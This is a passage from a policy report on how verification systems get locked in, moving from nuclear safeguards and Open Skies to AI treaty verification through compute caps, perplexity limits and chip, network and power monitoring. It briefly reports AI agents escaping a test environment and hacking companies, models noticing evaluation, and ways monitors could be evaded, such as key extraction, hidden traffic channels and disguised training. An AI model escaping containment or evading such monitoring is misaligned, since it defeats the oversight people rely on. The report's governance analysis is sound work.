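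- Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them.
- They thought that producing nuclear material independently was too difficult for most states.
- They believed that governments would not let inspectors search widely.
- They knew of no good method for finding hidden sites.

The first assumption was wrong, at least for Iraq. Baker judges that the others were true at the time but did not stay true for long. If he is right, a system that could find secret facilities did not meet the first condition for lock-in in the early 1970s, because nobody could have had one at an acceptable price, but it did by the 1990s.

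The agency first reread its existing agreements and concluded that they already gave it powers it had not been using, such as demanding design information earlier and taking environmental samples. In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material that should not be there. Some of the system's weakness had therefore come from habit, and the agency could correct it without new legal authority.

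The rest needed a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose template dates from 1997. A state that adopts it must also report on uranium mines, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, though a state that cannot provide access may offer a nearby location. Inspectors used these powers to sample three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium particles at all three, which Iran struggled to explain.

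Each state decides separately whether to adopt the protocol. In 2021, thirty years after the discovery in Iraq, 132 states had one in force alongside a comprehensive agreement. They made up more than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members and included most of those with significant nuclear activities. The agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 had undeclared material or activities.

The delay seems to have come largely from the legal procedure. Baker reports that the agency could make some changes by majority vote, such as using new technology at inspections, but national legislatures had to ratify wider inspection rights. Those wider rights took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. Both kinds of change responded to the same failure in the same decade, so the comparison is fairly informative, but wider inspections were also more intrusive and would have met more resistance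 under any procedure.

Baker concludes that the negotiators of the 1970s relied on fragile assumptions, built too little flexibility into the agreements and responded too slowly as the risks changed. The best counterargument, which Baker also gives, is that the negotiators worried flexibility could be used to weaken the system. A rule that lets a majority expand inspections can easily let a later majority cut them, and many governments in those negotiations wanted fewer inspections. Uranium producers, for example, opposed safeguards on mining. Iran's case gives this worry some support, because after Iran stopped implementing its Additional Protocol, it still had obligations under the older and more rigid agreement.

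The negotiators could in principle have made inspections easy to expand and hard to reduce. But governments that feared intrusive inspections would have had good reason to reject such a rule, and the treaty needed them as members.

Nuclear safeguards come closer to lock-in than any part of the test-ban network. By the 1990s most governments wanted a better method that was already available, but states with older agreements were entitled to keep them. Baker suggests that the law may also have some path dependence. For decades lawyers understood the Non-Proliferation Treaty to require only comprehensive safeguards agreements, partly because nothing stronger existed, and governments still do not generally see the Additional Protocol as an obligation under the treaty.

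It is unclear what the remaining states would have done if the protocol had been in the original template. Some would have refused it and stayed out of the treaty. Others would presumably have accepted it as a condition of membership, and can now refuse it without giving anything up. The early design appears to have given those states a veto, but nobody has established how many of them there are.

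### Film cameras under the Open Skies Treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in March 1992, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take pictures. Its text (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002) is much more specific about equipment than the safeguards agreements are. Article IV lists the permitted types of sensor and the finest detail each may record.

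| Sensor | Finest permitted resolution on the ground | Recording medium named in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | 30 centimeters | Black-and-white film |
| Video camera | 30 centimeters | Magnetic tape |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 centimeters | Black-and-white film or magnetic tape |
| Imaging radar | 3 meters | Magnetic tape |

The resolution limits were a political bargain over how much the members could learn. Spitzer (2019) explains in *Cooperative transparency* that 30 centimeters is fine enough to detect large military vehicles but too coarse to show a tank's antenna. The recording media were simply the products in common use at the time.

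The Open Skies Treaty entered into force in January 2002, after Russia ratified it in 2001. A German company had presented a large digital mapping camera in 2000. In 2005, according to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), the members were still flying with black-and-white film and camera technology from the 1960s. The working group responsible for sensors had been inactive for more than seven years. It began work on digital cameras in 2006, the members approved them in 2010, and Russia presented the first digital system for certification in September 2013. The first digital observation flight took place over Poland in July 2014, fourteen years after the camera came on the market.

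The treaty's rules for updating sensors were fairly permissive. A commission of all the members could improve existing types of sensor or add new ones, and the treaty specified that such decisions were not amendments. Members therefore did not have to ratify them, whereas a new monitoring technology under the test-ban treaty would need ratification. But the commission needed consensus, so any member could block a change. The commission admitted digital cameras as a kind of video camera, probably because the text tied optical cameras to film.

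Much of the work after 2006 concerned a real technical problem with digital cameras. A country might fly at the permitted height and later use software to extract details smaller than 30 centimeters. Orych (2015), in *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty*, explains that software can sometimes sharpen a digital image, while nobody can add detail to a film negative after developing it. The experts tested many ways of extracting extra detail. For example, some digital cameras stitch several pictures together, and Polish researchers checked whether the overlapping strips were sharper than the rest. They found no difference in over 2,000 results from almost 110 observers.

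The experts banned digital line scanners, which build a picture one row at a time. Some models could nearly double their resolution by combining two slightly offset rows of detectors, and inspectors had no physical way to disable this. The members also agreed that crews would erase the raw data after each flight, with experts from both sides watching.

Other delays were political. *Open Skies in Turbulence* (Spitzer, 2023) attributes most of the reservations before 2010 to Russia, which then became the first country to order digital cameras. A dispute between Greece and Turkey over whether Cyprus could join paralyzed the commission from January 2011 to July 2012. The United States then took eight months to sign the certification of Russia's system because some American agencies suspected it could gather too much information.

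These suspicions continued, and in March 2016 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital techniques gave Russia a significant advantage. Brookings' *The case for open skies* points out that American officials had already found the Russian sensors within the scope of the treaty, and that the United States was developing its own digital sensors. The objection therefore makes more sense as a complaint about Russian flights in general than about the new cameras.

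The commission had also tried to guard against obsolescence by giving some technical decisions an expiry date. Three of them were due to lapse at the end of 2005, so the revived working group had to rewrite them for newer technology. But in 2019 Germany was preparing an aircraft with thermal cameras that it could not get certified, because the old decision on certifying infrared line scanners had lapsed and the members had not yet agreed on one for modern devices. An expiry date forces members to review a rule, but it can leave them with none if they fail to agree on a replacement.

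Digital cameras meet the first two conditions for lock-in, since they were available and most members wanted them, but not the third, since the members eventually got them. The early choice of film delayed the switch by several years, but some of that delay came from neglect, an unrelated quarrel over Cyprus, and tests that any group of adversaries would have needed before trusting software.

The resolution limit has lasted longer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the 30-centimeter limit now allows less detail than commercial satellite images, which have a resolution of 25 centimeters. Article IV allows the commission to improve the capabilities of existing sensors, but Russia has regarded the limit as "enshrined" in the treaty. This looks like a disagreement over substance. The Russian military had opposed ratification for fear of espionage, so Russia would probably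 have resisted a finer limit in 1992 too.

In April 2020, The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet* reported that the United States was still testing its own digital cameras. The United States left the treaty that November, and Russia left the following year. The main American complaints were about Russian restrictions on where and how far American aircraft could fly, which better cameras would not have resolved.

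### Measuring warhead plutonium without a treaty

The Trilateral Initiative is the clearest example here of designing verification before settling treaty terms. The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched it in September 1996 to work out how the agency could verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. They had particular sites in mind, including a store that Russia was building at Mayak in the Urals. Shea (2001) explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the group developed equipment because it expected new agreements, although none of the parties had any legal commitment.

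The group had to let inspectors confirm what was in a closed container without learning anything secret about it. The shape, mass and exact composition of a weapon component are all classified. The nuclear powers have also promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other countries build nuclear weapons, and many IAEA inspectors come from countries that have none.

The experts designed a system called AVNG to check three attributes, which VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists as the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a gamma-ray detector can show that it is present. The same measurement gives the proportions of different isotopes, which can help identify weapons-grade plutonium because it contains relatively little plutonium-240.

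A second detector provides the mass. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the detector can estimate how much plutonium-240 is present by counting neutrons that arrive together. If the estimate is 240 grams, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6 percent of the plutonium, the container holds about 240 / 0.06 = 4,000 grams of plutonium.

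An information barrier, made up of shielded electronics and strict procedures, would compare each of these numbers with an agreed threshold and show inspectors only whether the item had passed. Staff would then seal and monitor the container.

The host country had to be sure that the machine would not leak secrets, and the inspectors that nobody had rigged it to pass every item. The inspectors would have to test it on unclassified plutonium, which might be quite different from the material they wanted to verify.

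By the time the initiative ended in 2002, the group had also drafted a model legal agreement and discussed how to pay for inspections. Political support had faded in Washington and Moscow. That year the two governments signed a strategic weapons treaty that, as Baker notes, had no verification methods of its own, which suggests that they had lost interest in verification generally. The equipment was not ready either. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built and demonstrated it. The demonstration took place in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

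The work did have some lasting value, because it showed that experts from rival nuclear powers could agree on a way to measure a secret object, and laboratories have continued to develop the technique. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* describes several American programs that prepare technical experts for future arms control. More recently, Mayhew and colleagues ran an exercise in which diplomats and military experts negotiated ways to verify warheads. They published their account in April 2026, after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons had expired without a replacement.

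The Trilateral Initiative is a case of disuse rather than lock-in, because the parties never came to want a term that the equipment ruled out. The design still reflected a guess about the terms. AVNG measured only plutonium, so the parties would have needed another instrument for weapons uranium. A passing result would also have shown only that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, not that the plutonium had come from a warhead. If governments had later wanted to count dismantled warheads, they could have kept the information barrier but would have needed a way to track each weapon from the missile to the container.

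## Would a limit set in training compute still measure what an AI treaty needs to restrict?

Like AVNG, most work on verifying AI agreements is based on a guess about the terms, in this case that a treaty would limit training compute. Some proposals for an agreement led by the United States and China would cap the FLOP used in a training run and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have already written compute thresholds into law. But in late 2026 two leading AI companies published data suggesting that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

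### Why lawmakers chose compute

Governments can't test whether a model would help someone break into computers or build a weapon until the model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Training compute is a more convenient measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before a run begins, so a rule can apply in advance. The largest runs need thousands of specialized chips, which outsiders can count. For years, models trained with more compute were also usually more capable.

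As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ that American states use. To reach 10²⁶ with the same data, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department settled on a replacement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the high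 thresholds in later American bills to this order.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Who can change the number, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Vetoed in 2024 | A state agency, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | State legislature |
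| Proposed California ballot measure | 10²⁶ | Proposal only | A commission |

The European threshold is the easiest to revise. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ as risky case by case, as the think tank Third Way notes.

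SB 53 counts more kinds of compute, but its threshold is harder to change. It includes the compute a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also excluded models below the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology now collects public comments on the definitions but cannot change them. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation.

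AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act also uses a 10²⁶ threshold and that Illinois has enacted its own frontier AI law. All these laws impose duties such as reporting incidents and publishing safety plans, but none forbids training a model above the threshold, which a treaty cap would do.

### How fast the proxy drifts

A fixed compute cap becomes looser as developers learn to get more from each operation. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives one of the more careful recent estimates of this effect. Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold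 gain. If the two gains multiply, reaching a given score took about 44 times less compute in 2025 than in 2019, with the requirement falling by a factor of about 1.9 each year.

At that rate, after three years a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow models that would have needed 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To keep the same limit on ability, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares this with two faster rates and gives the number of chips needed for a run at each lowered cap, assuming as before that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40 percent of the time for 100 days. On those assumptions, a run at the original cap needs about 29,000 chips.

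| Yearly fall in compute needed | After three years, a 10²⁶ cap admits what first took | Cap that would hold ability constant | Chips for a run at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han's results) | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 3.5-fold (their pace doubled) | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 650 |

The last column poses the biggest problem for a verification system. Negotiators can change the cap quickly if they agree, but inspectors who had prepared to watch clusters of 29,000 chips would then have to find clusters of 4,300 or 1,100. Many more organizations own clusters of that size, and smaller clusters are easier to hide, so the system's coverage would be harder to revise than the cap.

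The rate of 1.9 is probably too low for the largest models. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Their models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than the American threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little at that size but much more in large runs. If so, no single yearly rate applies to models of every size, and a treaty that lowered its cap on a fixed schedule would tighten too quickly for some developers and too slowly for others.

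Progress may also have accelerated. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Part of that growth came from developers using more compute, so it does not directly measure gains in efficiency. AI may also be speeding up progress by helping with the research. METR, an outside evaluator with close access to Anthropic, examined how far this was happening at the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions closely.

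More direct evidence came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases much less. They included models that had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes on the discussion site LessWrong. A commenter there cautions that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The American threshold may therefore still cover the largest runs, but it misses several models that were among the best in the world when they were released.

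backslashN thinks this is bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Some of those plans assume that algorithmic discoveries can safely become public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails once an unwatched cluster is large enough.

### Compute that a training cap overlooks

A developer can also make a model more capable in ways that a count of training operations captures poorly. The most important at present is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The compute this takes depends on the number and length of the attempts, so nobody can calculate it from the number of parameters and the size of the training text. SB 53 requires developers to count this compute, but a treaty that calculated training compute from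 those two figures alone would leave it out.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on text written by a larger one. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, and a model with 20 billion parameters then uses about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train on them. The smaller model's training run uses about a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap, but the model acquires some of the ability of the larger one, which took far more compute to train. Patel and Han's results suggest a similar but wider problem, since most of the efficiency gains they measured came from better data, and a meter on the chips would not measure data quality.

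Developers can also use more compute when a model runs, which often produces better answers to hard questions. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes a million tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much as it would use to write a thousand tokens.

Spreading a training run over many sites leaves its total compute unchanged but makes that total harder to detect. If twenty data centers equally share a run of 10²⁶ operations, each performs 5 × 10²⁴, half the European threshold. To enforce the cap, inspectors would have to add up the sites' records, which would require knowing that all twenty were working on the same model.

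A binding cap would still slow the leading companies, because at any given time a developer with less compute can usually build only a less capable model. But the models it allows would keep getting more capable, at a rate nobody knows in advance.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

Interest in other limits grew during 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into at least two companies, one of them the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said companies might have to "pace" development. Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability.

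*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that, as a first step, AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. A government or an agreement among companies could then set a limit, such as letting each company use at most 10 percent of its compute for AI research.

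The main argument for limiting research compute is that if a rule postpones only large training runs, researchers go on finding better algorithms with smaller experiments. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump when the next large run begins, or that a rival could steal. Limiting research compute should slow the discovery of those improvements, which is one cause of the drift that a training cap has to be repeatedly adjusted for.

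*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the accounts might work. A company would log each job's purpose, user, model, data, chip type and chip-hours. Auditors would convert chip-hours on different chips into a common unit, decide which jobs were capabilities research, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent.

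According to Lifland, auditors would have to establish that the jobs they can see match the reported categories and that the company has no other chips they can't see. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 20 percent for capabilities research might be using 26 percent, which is 30 percent more than it declared. The same error would be larger in proportion to a 10 percent cap.

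The share of compute spent on capabilities research is also an imperfect proxy. A company that doubles its stock of chips can double its research without changing that share, so a treaty would probably need to limit the total as well. It would also have to define capabilities research. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could improve both its safety and its commercial value, and companies would have an incentive to describe it as safety work. Lifland also warns that a company could do research on models it had supposedly deployed for customers, or use another company's models.

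Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it expected the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing. In December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving AI companies could use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

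### Limiting perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-quarter has a loss of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

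Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors but that the need for common measures was more urgent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that, a week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on a series of limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

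Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute, because better algorithms and data lower it even when compute stays the same. OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own code that it kept out of training, illustrate this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, which gives some early warning of what the finished model may be able to do.

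Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it for a limit. The first is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures he cites for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

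| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that required safeguards below a loss of 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

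Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or format the training text differently from the test text. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a broad test of ability, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, which auditors would be more likely to catch.

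The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. He compares four recent Claude models on an automated test for misaligned behavior, where scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). He admits that this evidence is preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI worries instead about models with lower loss, which it has found can do more without writing out their reasoning and are therefore harder to monitor.

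The first objection is the best supported, because data from both companies back it, but it applies mainly to a limit based on loss alone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposed limits as based only partly on perplexity, and Kaplan's summary of the proposal mentions loss "and other measurements". Perplexity also registers the better algorithms that a compute threshold like SB 53's misses, though it misses reinforcement learning, which the threshold counts.

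Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own text and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. This obstacle would matter more in a treaty than in a voluntary arrangement. Governments would need a common test text that no developer had trained on. Somebody would have to keep it secret from developers, because a developer that obtained it could raise or lower its score.

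Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds measurements of the finished model's ability, its success at evading monitors in tests, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check these measurements. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI and people's ability to monitor it deserve as much attention as performance.

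### What a system built to count training runs could check

If governments had already built a verification system for a training-compute cap, with chip inventories, usage logs and inspections of large data centers, its usefulness for other limits would depend on the limit.

| Quantity limited | What inspectors would need | Could the existing system provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in one training run | Chip inventories, usage logs and a way to link sites | Yes, for clusters it covers |
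| Share of compute used for AI research | The same, plus the purpose of every job | Partly |
| Perplexity of the base model | Access to the model and a secret test text | No |
| Ability of the finished model | Access to the model and skilled testers | No |

Research allocation is the closest match, because auditors would start with the same chips and many of the same records. But a system designed to find large runs can ignore small jobs, which make up most of research. Ten thousand experiments of 10²² FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10²⁶, yet none would come near the threshold. The logs would have to cover every job and record its purpose, which can't be determined from a count of operations.

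Measuring perplexity would require very little equipment. Passing a billion tokens of test text through a model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of a training run. Getting access would be harder, because a foreign inspectorate would have to test an unreleased model and be sure that the developer had supplied the right one. Records of chip use can show that a large training run took place, and might help to show that a developer had not hidden a second model, but inspectors could not use them to determine the model's perplexity or its score on a test of ability.

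The chip inventory would remain useful under most of these limits. Lifland argues that almost any pacing rule depends on it, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. This applies even to rules about safeguards, since a company might switch the safeguards off on hidden machines. Governments that began by counting chips would therefore lose less if the limit changed to a different unit than governments that began with sensors able to recognize only large training runs. The chip and data-center devices they had chosen would determine how much of the system they could change after installation.

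### A first filter or a lasting standard

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they make it easy to decide which developers deserve attention. A regulator with a small staff can use one number to exclude thousands of harmless models and then examine the rest in other ways. The European law already works roughly like this, since the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Regulators can change the number if it turns out to be wrong. The proposed ballot measure *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* would have let a commission adjust its 10²⁶ threshold by regulation.

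The debate has also moved beyond training compute. Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, companies and researchers had proposed limits on research compute and perplexity. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California officials had also recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. People who felt bound to the original threshold would probably have spent that year arguing about its size.

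However, the 10²⁶ threshold suggests that a provisional number can last longer than planned. It began as a stopgap in an order that was in force for less than fifteen months, and three years later two of the largest American states use it in law. California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let an agency replace its threshold, but the old definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted. Companies are also building routines around the current figure. The National Law Review advises them to carry out a "threshold analysis" to find out whether SB 53 applies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks.

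This is not yet lock-in. A lower threshold is available, and Anthropic has asked for 10²⁵ since June 2026, so the first two conditions are at least arguably met. But there is no evidence in the record that the difficulty of changing the old number has kept legislators from adopting the new one. They removed the Attorney General's power because of ordinary political opposition, and six months is a short time to amend a law. The case for lock-in would be stronger if California still used 10²⁶ several years from now, after most legislators preferred another figure.

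A treaty would make the limit harder to revise, because a party that benefited from the old number could refuse to change it. Suppose two countries accept the same cap of 10²⁶ operations, and one country's developers are two years ahead in algorithms. If algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year, those developers would get as much from one operation as the other country's would get from about 3.5 operations. The leading country would have good reason to prefer a fixed compute cap to a limit on ability, much as the magnitude 4.75 limit would have favored the country whose test site gave weaker seismic signals. Its advantage would also be harder to detect than a difference in geology, since its developers would have no reason to publish their methods.

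The harm from an outdated compute threshold depends on how the treaty uses it. If compute only determined which developers inspectors should visit, and other measurements determined what those developers could build, inspectors would miss some developers. If compute were itself the limit, the treaty would allow every developer to build the models that the parties had meant to prevent.

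## Which parts of AI verification hardware are hard to change once installed?

Nobody can rewire a chip after it leaves the factory, whereas governments could lower a compute threshold by agreeing on a new number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for AI. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using the people-based layers fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on their unsolved problems.

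### Circuits and keys

Some recent AI chips already offer confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it and lets the chip prove to an outsider which code it is running. The proof depends on a private key, a secret number stored in the chip. Inspectors could use this feature to confirm that a company had run an agreed test on a particular model, without seeing the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* expresses doubt that the protection would hold against everything a state could try. A chip's owner can open it, probe it and perhaps extract the key.

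On-chip features also cannot show that the chip has no hidden functions. Harack and colleagues write that it is infeasible to check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. A saboteur could alter a few transistors during manufacture or swap one piece of silicon inside the package, and the owner could not patch either change afterwards.

Changing a circuit means replacing the chip, so Harack and colleagues expect that a new on-chip mechanism would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. It might also need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Experts consulted by the UN board disagreed widely about whether such mechanisms could work between rival states. Some thought they could be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought this was impossible.

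### Firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. It could log the chip's work or report the chip's location when queried. It could also disable the chip unless its owner regularly renewed a license. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists this license requirement among the ways to reduce the need for inspectors.

A manufacturer can change firmware remotely, so firmware mistakes need not last long. But firmware reports are only as reliable as the circuits underneath, because somebody who extracts the key from them can forge the reports. Chips with secure boot run only firmware that carries an approved digital signature, normally the manufacturer's. Under a treaty, this would let an American company alter a function that Chinese inspectors had already approved, so the inspectors would have to examine every update. The data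 a chip uses to check signatures is usually fixed in hardware. The parties might therefore be unable to hand control of updates to a joint body later, unless the chip's designers had allowed for it.

### Network taps and power sensors

Engineers can attach other devices to existing data centers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It would compute hashes of the traffic, short fingerprints that change if the data changes at all. The company would keep the data, and inspectors would receive only the hashes. Inspectors could later pick a hash and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, where a computer would check it without showing it to them. If the company sent different data, the hash would not match.

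Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of records. If a company had misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. If it had misreported 0.01 percent, inspectors would need about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

However, these taps would not show what happened inside the data center. A company could train a forbidden model there, and the taps would only make it hard to get the model out unnoticed. Even for that, the device would have to remove hidden channels, because a company could encode messages in packet headers or in the timing of its traffic.

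Replacing a tap is ordinary engineering work. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they designed it for data centers with 100,000 chips or more. Passive optical splitters let each side see what the other's equipment is sending, so neither has to trust the other's processors. This should make upgrades easier, because a government would not have to prove that its new processor was trustworthy.

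Power sensors reveal less about the work but are simpler to install. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

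An alarm means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. The detector was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. The experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

The recordings of permitted work may be harder to replace than the sensor. With recordings from a single session, a simpler version of the detector flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors would have to make several visits and ensure that nobody was secretly training a model during them. Kimpson used 340 windows of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training made the detector miss one disguised run completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. A new chip or a new kind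 of service would presumably need new recordings, so the system could be expensive to keep current if a company often changes its models.

### Re-running work and registering chips

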